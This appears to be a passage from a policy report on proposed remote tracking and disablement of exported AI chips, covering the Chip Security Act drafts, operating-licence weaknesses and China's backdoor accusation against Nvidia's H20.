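The 2024 numbering has a flaw, however, that could cause problems even when a licence has a narrow purpose. A chip rejects any licence numbered lower than the last one it used, so a thief who could sign and load a licence with the highest possible number would make the chip reject every genuine licence afterwards. An engineer could prevent this by making the chip accept only the next number in the sequence.

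An attacker could also disable chips by keeping the licence provider offline until their licences expire. If every chip renews when it has 30 days left, an outage shorter than that disables none of them, but if licences last one day, a one-day outage can disable the whole fleet. Shorter licences therefore give the supplier tighter control but also shorten the outage an attacker needs.

A location lock is easier to abuse because the attacker may not need a key. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could flood landmark servers with traffic so that they can't take part in location checks. This causes only missing data and some extra work if a failed check leads to an inquiry, but if a failed check locks the chip, the same attack could disable chips that are where they should be.

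Shutdown commands and licences are secure only if nobody can forge their signatures. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in wide use today, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has issued standards for signature methods designed to resist such attacks. A maker could build those methods into future chips. But Petrie's 2024 scheme stores the provider's public key in memory that nobody can change, so if the signature method used with that key were broken, the maker might have no way to repair chips it had already sold. An attacker could then forge licences to let those chips run without restriction, or forge commands to shut them down.

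The narrow design answers much of Nvidia's objection about hackers, but less of its objection about who holds control. Hendrycks and colleagues compare licensing to the iPhone feature that deactivates a lost or stolen phone. Nvidia rejects comparisons with smartphones because the user chooses and controls those features. It likens a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia is right about this difference, because an operating licence lets the supplier lock out the chip's owner.

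Nvidia has since become more willing to track chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's assessment that the company's November overhaul departs from its past opposition to tighter controls. The software Nvidia will now require neoclouds to use only reads a GPU's settings, so it can't disable the chip.

### Foster's plan for a licensing bill

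Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wants to go further than tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that he planned stricter legislation in the new year, which would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and verification before a chip could connect.

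Foster has held a version of this idea since at least May 2025, when Reuters reported that he was preparing a bill. It would make regulators write one set of rules for tracking chips and another for preventing them from booting, or starting up, without a proper licence under export controls.

When the check happens would matter to an importer. A check at start-up affects a running chip only when it next restarts, which could be weeks away. A check before connection might let a chip work alone but stop it from joining others in a large training run, depending on what "connect" means in the final text.

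If a chip's licence expired every 90 days, the importer would depend on the issuer for as long as it used the chip. The supplier state would have nothing to withhold later if the chip received one permanent licence, even if the chip checked it at every start-up. Foster's outline does not specify whether the licences would expire, who would issue them or whether the requirement would cover chips already abroad.

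## What the Chip Security Act would require

Foster's licensing bill is still only a plan, but the Chip Security Act could become law within weeks. The Act deals mainly with locating exported chips. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025. The changes matter to importers because the original bill could have led to remote disablement, and later versions have limited that possibility without removing it.

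Representative Bill Huizenga (R-Michigan) sponsors the House bill, and Senator Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) sponsors its Senate counterpart. The bill leaves the detailed rules to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, so importers would learn much of what they want to know only after the law passed.

### From a built-in feature to a choice of checks

Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) on 15 May 2025. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have had to require location verification on every covered chip before it went abroad. The bill defined a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism". This definition is close to circular because it covers what a mechanism may be made of but not what it does, so a kill switch would fit it.

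Two drafts followed that summer and were nearly identical in substance. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, would have replaced the whole bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, adapted it for the annual defence bill. Both gave the Secretary a year instead of 180 days, and both added four examples of a chip security mechanism:

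- periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company or its subsidiary that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them
- a timing check with a landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary decides can verify location "with significant confidence"

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further rewrite. The vote was 42 to 0 by roll call, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*, not a voice vote as some coverage described. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages. The committee kept the one-year deadline and a choice of about four methods, but the method must now allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern".

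Huizenga kept this aim in the most detailed version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the House defence bill in June. A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names. This makes the test easier for an honest buyer to pass. In the Kuala Lumpur example, a reply within 6 milliseconds shows that a chip is not in China, and the chip no longer has to reply within the 2 milliseconds that would rule out Singapore.

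| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Verify whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 days |
| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Same | A failure to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, if the final rule includes a reporting duty |
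| Study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years, then annually for 3 years |
| What follows the study | The Secretary must require any mechanism found appropriate | The Secretary must require any enhancement identified | The Secretary may require enhancements |
| Can any foreign policy objective justify an addition? | Yes | Yes | No |

The June amendment also makes the main requirement depend on a preliminary study. The Secretary must first recommend mechanisms that are effective, technically feasible and affordable, and the requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. If the study found that timing checks were unreliable, the Secretary could rely on inspections. The June text does not require any chip to report its own position.

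The options would depend on the buyer. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could vouch for its own chips, but a Malaysian bank that runs its own servers probably could not. This is because the certifying American company must keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Secretary would choose whether to check the bank's chips through inspections, timing checks or some other method.

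Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the inspection option is too weak because "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice. Owners could then move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. This worry is reasonable, given the alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case. Fixing the problem would also subject honest importers to more surprise visits.

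### Who receives the data

The May 2025 bill would have required export licence holders to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The licence holder is usually the seller, so an importer could expect its supplier to report on it to BIS, but only if the supplier had such information.

The June amendment lowers that threshold. The final rule may require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Because honest operators' chips can also fail checks, BIS would probably receive many reports about chips that had never moved. The Secretary must take into account a "reasonable time" for people to verify or repair the mechanism, but the amendment leaves its length to the rule.

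Since May 2025, the bill has also allowed the Secretary to keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user. The August draft still contained a drafter's query in brackets, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June 2026 amendment gives little detail on this, but it greatly widens the duty to supply the information. In May 2025 the duty fell only on licence holders. Under the amendment it could fall on anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution, oversight or physical security, which might include the firm that guards the data centre. A ministry that wants to hide its data centres would have the same worry about this record as about the registry that Avellar and Grunewald suggest.

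### The route to a kill switch

The May 2025 bill required location verification and ordered a study of what else to add. Within a year, the Secretary would have had to examine several kinds of mechanism, including workload verification (checking what a chip is computing) and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The study's aims included serving "any national security or foreign policy objective of the United States" that the Secretary considered appropriate. Any mechanism the Secretary found appropriate would become compulsory on exported chips within two years of the study's completion.

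The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that campaigns against encryption backdoors, took modifying functionality to mean either degrading a chip's performance or installing a kill switch. This is a fair reading, since it is hard to see how else the government would want to modify a smuggled chip. But the Center went too far in arguing that American manufacturers would, in effect, be installing a kill switch on their products. The bill ordered only a study, and a kill switch would follow only if a Secretary chose one.

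The Center did have grounds for thinking a Secretary might. It cited two 2024 reports, from the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security, that proposed building controls into chips. RAND's ideas included renewable licences and limits on which chips can communicate with each other.

The foreign policy clause was more worrying for an honest importer than the passage on smuggled chips. The studies of chip functionality covered only illicitly acquired chips, but the Secretary could have added a mechanism to every exported chip to serve any foreign policy objective, which could include winning a trade dispute with the country that bought the chips.

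In the July and August 2025 drafts, the sponsors removed workload verification and the modification of smuggled chips from the list of study topics. They also added a clause about kill switches. But they kept the foreign policy objective and the requirement that the Secretary impose any enhancement the study identified.

The June 2026 amendment removes that objective from the study. The remaining aims are ensuring compliance with export law, detecting diversion, monitoring smuggling intermediaries, preserving American technological leadership, implementing the mechanisms in an orderly way, and responding to industry feedback. The Secretary "may" now require enhancements, whereas earlier versions used "shall".

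The Act still leaves two openings for remote disablement. First, the study must cover "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" for preventing unauthorised use of chips, which remote disablement would do. Second, a Secretary could then try to justify it as a way to improve compliance. An opponent could reply that an enhancement has to improve a mechanism for detecting diversion, and that remote disablement detects nothing. The opponent has the better argument, but an importer would be relying on an American official to accept it.

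The clause about kill switches also leaves an opening. Under the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here is the location lock described earlier. The clause makes clear that Congress is not ordering a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the Secretary from requiring one. Replacing "direct" with "authorize" would make the clause much stronger, and changing the wording to "the Secretary may not require" would make it a ban.

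A ban on requiring disablement might not be enough if it applied only to this Act. The Secretary has wide powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and the June amendment expressly does not require any limit on them. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences, as it did for the H200, so a determined Secretary might try to make disablement one of those conditions without using the Chip Security Act.

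Elsewhere, the June text still lets the Secretary require different mechanisms for different regions and companies in light of "foreign policy objectives", national security and the risk of diversion. Washington could therefore ask for an annual stock count in a friendly country and constant timing checks in one it was quarrelling with. The stricter checks would irritate that country and might insult it, but they would not stop the chips from running.

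### Other protections an importer would look for

Besides a ban on disablement, a cautious importer would want limits on how the US government uses the location data, notice of new rules, a way to appeal and a bar on later expansion. Of these, the June amendment provides most fully for notice. The Secretary must consult the public, publish proposed rules within 270 days and seek comments on who has to comply and how they should share information securely. The amendment's clearest concession to foreign governments is that the proposal must also explain how the rules would work in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, and offer flexibility where those laws call for it.

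The amendment gives the owner of a flagged chip reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism, but no right to see the evidence or respond before BIS acts.

**Use of the data.** The Secretary must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing enhanced mechanisms, but this instruction does not limit who in the US government may use the record of chips. The amendment also applies the confidentiality section of the Export Control Reform Act. That section keeps some information, such as licence applications, from public release unless the Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. This would help a bank that didn't want competitors to learn how many chips it has, but it would do little for a defence ministry worried about the Pentagon, which the Secretary must consult when writing the rules.

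The amendment gives importers no right of appeal. It also carries over the part of the 2018 Act that exempts export-control decisions from the usual statutory route for challenging a federal agency in court. A foreign company that BIS wrongly suspected of diversion could write to BIS or ask its own government to complain. It might also persuade Nvidia to take up its case, since Nvidia would want to keep the customer.

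The Act provides for later expansion of its requirements. If the president signs it on 31 December 2026, the main requirement is due by the end of 2027. Studies of enhancements are then due by the end of each year from 2028 to 2031, and the Secretary has up to two years after each study to impose new mechanisms. The last could be imposed as late as the end of 2033.

The enhancements would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An importer that bought all its chips in 2028 and left them in place would therefore avoid mechanisms introduced in 2030. If it bought more chips in 2032, those might need the mechanisms. It might also have to add them to its old chips before selling the old chips to another company in the same country.

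The June amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware, though it does not prohibit such a requirement. It also allows for the use of firmware, through which a maker could add a licence check to a chip after the sale.

The Secretary can waive the requirements only if they unduly burden American competitiveness, they conflict with national security, and other export powers have failed to deal with a large enough supply of foreign chips. An importer can't apply for a waiver on the grounds that its own chips are well guarded. But the Secretary must recommend to Congress any changes that would allow more flexible exports of chips with these mechanisms, which is the bill's main benefit to buyers.

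### Supporters and opponents

The bill's sponsors present it as a way to stop smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military". Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical help and industry feedback. This input may partly explain the longer deadlines and wider choice of methods.

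John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, said the Chip Security Act would advance the president's AI plan by "implementing location verification and denying our adversaries access to computing power". Better location checks could keep chips from China by catching smugglers, so denying access need not involve disabling chips. Outside Congress, FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill as a way to make export controls more effective.

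In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That description fits timing checks across a large fleet much better than inspections, which BIS has carried out for years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also doubts that location checks would achieve much, because a chip in a Singapore server might belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company that is training a model. The June amendment's record of end-users would partly address this problem, but it would further reduce buyers' privacy.

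Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. He recalled that Nvidia representatives working with him on technical questions told him the company could implement the measures, reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting from *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

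Foster co-sponsored the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But it is consistent with Nvidia's announcement, less than three weeks after the article, that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The announcement makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible, although Nvidia has not shown that its software can withstand a determined smuggler.

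In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip-export provisions in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Those provisions include a ban on some sales to China as well as the Chip Security Act, so the lobbying doesn't show how strongly either company objects to tracking.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

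After the 42–0 vote, the bill's supporters turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets American defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so it is an attractive bill to attach other proposals to. By mid-July the Chip Security Act was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing denounced the package within days.

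The last important holdout was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. His committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang the same day. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls but conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

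*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill, and that Scott's was the final approval they needed. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act is not law. Negotiators have yet to release the final defence bill, which both chambers must then pass and the president must sign.

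The final wording could differ from the June amendment. Faisal describes the measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that it still allows a choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three bills, said at the hearing that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. A timing check can offer roughly that precision. When the final text appears, importers should check whether the kill-switch clause still depends on the word "direct" and whether the study again includes the foreign policy objective.

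## China's accusation that the H20 contains a backdoor

Chinese regulators cited American calls for chip tracking in a complaint against Nvidia when the Chip Security Act was less than three months old and had not advanced in Congress. The complaint concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it anyway, and Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The administration reversed itself in mid-July. Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

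China did not welcome the H20's return. Its commerce ministry denied asking for the reversal, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Two members of Trump's cabinet had also added to Chinese scepticism by calling the H20 a "fourth-generation" chip and saying that its sale could curb the growth of Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberately planted backdoors, and suggested that people in highly confidential posts use Chinese chips. Two days later the White House told agencies in its new AI Action Plan to explore "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips.

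### The summons of 31 July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia on 31 July. In a short public statement, it said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, but did not describe them. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions on exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting material.

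English versions of the remark about the experts differ. In Geopolitechs' translation, Nvidia's technologies for computing chips are mature, which need not mean that any chip on sale contains them. In TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, the experts reveal that Nvidia's chips "have" these technologies. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) makes the strongest claim, reporting that the CAC asserted the H20 has a backdoor because the technologies are "built into the chip". The state news agency Xinhua's own English report, carried in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), keeps the ambiguity by saying that the technologies "of Nvidia chips have matured". The CAC did not say that anyone had found a shutdown function in an H20, though its demand for an explanation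 implied that there was something to find.

One of the experts may have been Bill Foster, the congressman and physicist who now plans a licensing bill. Ten days after the summons, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said he had called the technology mature. If the CAC was relying on Foster, its evidence was a politician's opinion of what engineers could build, which he gave to support his own proposal.

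The CAC cited three laws, and Geopolitechs identifies the relevant articles as Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, Article 44 of the Data Security Law and Article 64 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Each allows officials to summon a company after discovering a significant risk. None of the quoted provisions requires officials to publish their findings. A summons is not normally a penalty, and the fine for failing to fix or report a security defect is at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

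A formal cybersecurity review would have threatened Nvidia much more than the summons did. The CAC opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and companies outside the ruling's scope became wary of buying them. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons, but Nvidia's customers knew what had happened to Micron.

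The next day a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" called for "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. News outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. But the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, pointed out that it never appeared in the printed paper. A commentator named Meng Fanzhe posted it on one of the newspaper's WeChat accounts and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy". The project's director, David Bandurski, considers it an attack-dog tactic, unlike the formal commentaries that carry the leadership's agreed view. The commentary therefore adds little to the CAC's statement as evidence of what China's leaders believed.

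### Nvidia's denial and David Reber's post

Nvidia replied on 31 July that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". Read literally, this denial doesn't cover a chip built to shut itself down after a set number of hours, since that would need no remote access.

A blog post on 5 August closed that gap by also denying that the chips contained kill switches or spyware. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* identifies the author as David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer. Besides the warning about hackers and the comparison with a car dealer's remote parking brake described earlier, the post contains several claims that bear on whether an importer should believe the denial.

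Reber offers no evidence for his central claim, that the chips have no such functions, so buyers who already distrusted Nvidia had no new reason to trust it. He lists "independent validation" among the ways companies should achieve product security, but he doesn't name any outside laboratory that has examined an H20.

Reber also argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them, and that until recently this policy was "universally held and beyond question". But the American government proposed deliberate access in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, his own main example. The Chip Security Act, as it stood when he wrote, could also have led a Secretary of Commerce to require a kill switch. Because the law can change, what it required in August 2025 gives little assurance to an importer planning to use its chips for five years.

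Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown as proof that industry removes weaknesses when it learns of them. These two processor flaws could let a program read data it should not see, and companies and governments did respond quickly after researchers disclosed them in 2018. But the flaws had already been in widely used processors for years, even though nobody had been trying to hide them, which is a worrying sign of how long discovery can take.

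Reber's most important distinction is between optional software that the user controls and a mechanism wired into the chip. He accepts tools for diagnostics, monitoring and updates if the user knows about them and consents, but rejects a hard-wired kill switch as "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

This conflates where a control sits with who commands it. A switch on the circuit board that only the owner can flip is hard-wired but threatens nobody. James Petrie's 2024 design for an operating licence would arrive as a firmware update, which is software, yet the owner could not remove it without the maker's signature. For an importer, the useful questions are whether it can refuse a control and whether the control can stop the chip.

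Nvidia's location software matched Reber's description of an acceptable tool while customers could choose whether to install it. It has matched less well since Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds must use it, because neoclouds can't replace Nvidia as a supplier and so have little choice but to consent.

Reber is right that hardware has a special disadvantage, because a flaw in the circuits lasts as long as the chip, whereas an owner can uninstall a program. But software can change after the sale, so a customer who has read the published code of one version of Nvidia's agent would have to read the next version as well.

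### Three things "backdoor" could mean

The accusation could mean that the H20 contains a hidden function, that someone could misuse a feature Nvidia has disclosed, or that American law may later require a function the chip lacks today. Chinese statements moved between these meanings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The most detailed public case for a hidden function is Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), published on 10 August. It says a designer could add a shutdown circuit to the H20's power management module. A certain temperature, voltage or running time could trigger the circuit to cut the power or push the voltage to a level that makes the chip malfunction. The program that starts the chip could also check the chip's location or authorisation and refuse to run. Or an attacker could deliver an instruction through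 an update to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. Because Nvidia sells the H20 almost only in China, using such a function would cause no "collateral damage" elsewhere.

That last point is a good one, because a China-only chip would be convenient for a state that wanted to disable only Chinese computers. But the whole account concerns what a designer could do. An unnamed expert at Qianxin, a Chinese security company, says that this kind of hardware backdoor would be relatively easy to add during production, though expensive. The post does not report that anyone opened an H20, examined its firmware or watched one shut down.

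Yuyuan Tantian's simplest example, that chips sold to China could switch off after 500 hours of use, is hard to believe. Chinese companies had been using H20s since 2024 and would have noticed if they shut down after about three weeks of continuous running. Their experience does not rule out a longer timer or a secret signal that nobody had yet sent.

As of early December 2026, neither the CAC nor anyone else has published technical proof of a hidden tracking or shutdown function in the H20. This isn't strong evidence that the chip has no such function, since a well-hidden one is very hard to find by inspection. The trackers that American investigators hid in some shipments don't prove that the H20 contains one, because they were separate devices.

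There is much better evidence that someone could use disclosed features in these ways. Yuyuan Tantian cites a report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which found that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already have many of the functions needed to govern AI chips after sale. A week before the summons, the White House also wrote of "existing" location verification features. Engineers have since built a rudimentary location check for the H100, which is from the same Hopper generation as the H20. Calling the technology "mature" was still an exaggeration, because when Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence in May 2026, the service could not collect signed reports from Hopper chips.

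As for remote shutdown, Nvidia could sign an update that would disable an H20 if the owner installed it. Phones, routers and cars that accept only their maker's updates, including those made in China, carry the same risk. The concern is reasonable, but the CAC could have known about this risk without discovering anything in the H20.

The evidence is strongest for a function that the law may later require, given the Chip Security Act and Foster's plan for operating licences. None of this proves anything about the H20s that Nvidia had already sold. A function required by a published law also wouldn't be a backdoor, because buyers would have been told about it.

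So the public evidence supports worries about misused features and future law, but not the claim that Nvidia sold China a chip with a secret switch, which is what most people would understand by "backdoor".

### Crypto AG, a supplier whose denials were false

China had at least one good reason not to accept Nvidia's word. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF, drawing on an internal CIA history, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies weakened the machines so they could read customers' messages. The German service left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

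Iran came close to exposing the operation in 1992, when it arrested Crypto AG salesman Hans Bühler and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler knew nothing about the operation. He aired his suspicions after his release, and the company denied rigging its machines. Its customers had no published proof that it was lying, and the full story didn't come out for almost three decades.

Like Bühler, most of Crypto AG's employees did not know the truth, so they could have denied the rumours sincerely. Nvidia's Reber may likewise believe every word of his post and still be wrong, if a small group of engineers or a contractor added a backdoor without telling him.

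The comparison with Crypto AG is limited because the CIA owned that company and valued it mainly as a source of intelligence, with the profits as a bonus. Nvidia belongs to ordinary shareholders, who would lose a great deal if anyone found a hidden switch. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told China Daily that a real backdoor would be Nvidia's "self-dug grave", because customers around the world might abandon its chips (reprinted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025)). That risk gives Nvidia a strong reason not to cooperate willingly, but it is less reassuring about what the company would do under a secret legal order.

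A weakened cipher lets a spy read messages every day without the victim noticing, so the agencies could exploit Crypto AG for decades. The first large-scale use of a kill switch, however, would reveal that it exists. A government would probably save it for a war or a very serious crisis, which makes it less valuable in ordinary times. For the same reason, years of normal operation are little evidence that a chip doesn't have one.

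China and the Soviet Union distrusted Crypto AG's Western connections and never bought its cipher machines, which protected them from any backdoor in those machines. They could refuse because they were able to make their own. China can't refuse foreign AI chips as easily, because its own manufacturers can't yet meet demand, and this shortage has shaped its decisions about Nvidia since the summons.

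### Why Beijing made the accusation

Chinese officials may have feared a backdoor in the H20, wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, or wanted something from Washington, and they may have had all three motives at once. Each motive leads to a different expectation about what China would do next.

| | Security concern | Support for Chinese chipmakers | Bargaining with Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips restricted | Any from a maker that Beijing distrusts, especially chips made only for China | Those that Chinese chips can replace | Whichever are useful in the current talks |
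| Buyers restricted most | Government, military and critical infrastructure | Any that a Chinese maker could supply | No particular group |
| Reason to relax | Proof from Nvidia, or a reassuring inspection | A shortage of Chinese chips | An American concession |

In the weeks around the summons, Chinese authorities sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This pattern is consistent with concern about security, but also with an effort to create customers for Huawei, since public bodies and their contractors are the easiest buyers to direct.

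Doing without the H20 was convenient for China. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes the chip's processing power as roughly comparable with that of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and reports pressure on Chinese AI companies to buy domestic processors. This comparison leaves out Nvidia's software advantage, since programmers had spent almost 20 years writing software for CUDA. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, told China Daily that the security concerns would speed up the adoption of Chinese chips.

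Yuyuan Tantian seems to have had the same aim in its post. After explaining how the H20 might be sabotaged, it complains that the chip has only about 20% of the H100's computing power and falls short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard, at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt against a required 0.5. It ends by reminding readers that they can choose not to buy the chip. A writer who was sure that the H20 contained an American off switch would have little need to discuss its energy efficiency.

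The timing somewhat supports the bargaining explanation. The summons came days after trade talks between the two countries in Stockholm, as Chen noted in *For Nvidia* (2025). It also came two weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales again, so the accusation can't have been meant to win that concession, though it might have been meant to devalue it. If Beijing could present the H20 as an outdated and possibly dangerous chip that it had never asked for, American negotiators would find it harder to demand something in return.

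The RTX Pro 6000D was another chip that Nvidia had cut down for the Chinese market. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing it and cancel their orders. According to the newspaper, Chinese regulators had recently compared domestic chips with the Nvidia products that American rules still allowed and concluded that the domestic ones were as good or better.

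Support for Chinese chipmakers explains the decision better than a fear of backdoors does. The reported comparison was about performance, which has nothing to do with whether a chip has a hidden switch. The order also went to commercial internet companies, well beyond the government work that the H20 guidance had stressed. Fear of backdoors could still have played a part, since a security regulator gave the order and a fear of chips made only for China would apply to this chip as well as the H20.

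In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. If Beijing had made its accusation to get better chips, it should have bought the H200 quickly, but it held back. In May 2026 Nvidia's Colette Kress said that the company had yet to earn any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in. In mid-July an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

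The delay doesn't rule out bargaining over something else, such as tariffs or the newer Blackwell chips. But that explanation would fit whether China accepted or refused an American offer, so it doesn't predict much.

By then Beijing had begun to allow some purchases. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of the chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. That is a small allowance, given that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell processors. The article attributes China's earlier reluctance to fears that imports would hold back its chip industry and that American chips posed a cybersecurity risk.

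Feng (2026) reports in *Game-changer?* that buyers had to explain why they needed Nvidia's chip instead of a Chinese one. Analysts quoted there saw the purchases as a way to ease a shortage of computing power for training while domestic chipmakers caught up. The reports attribute the policy change to demand, and none mentions new security proof from Nvidia. If the CAC's question about backdoors had been the main obstacle, one would expect an answer before the imports.

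A sincere security concern could still explain part of this. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide, so a hidden switch in the standard model would also endanger American allies, and someone outside China might find it. A low limit on imports also reduces what China could lose if Washington managed to disable the chips. However, H200s bound for China had to pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tested samples, and a government that seriously feared tampering would have disliked that route.

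The first H200 deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that China granted case by case, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them. Keeping the chips there would protect mainland networks from a spying device and Chinese manufacturers from lost sales, but it would not stop someone from disabling ByteDance's chips remotely.

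Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, well below the reported limit of 200,000. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China was refusing most deliveries. It cites Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise's view that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

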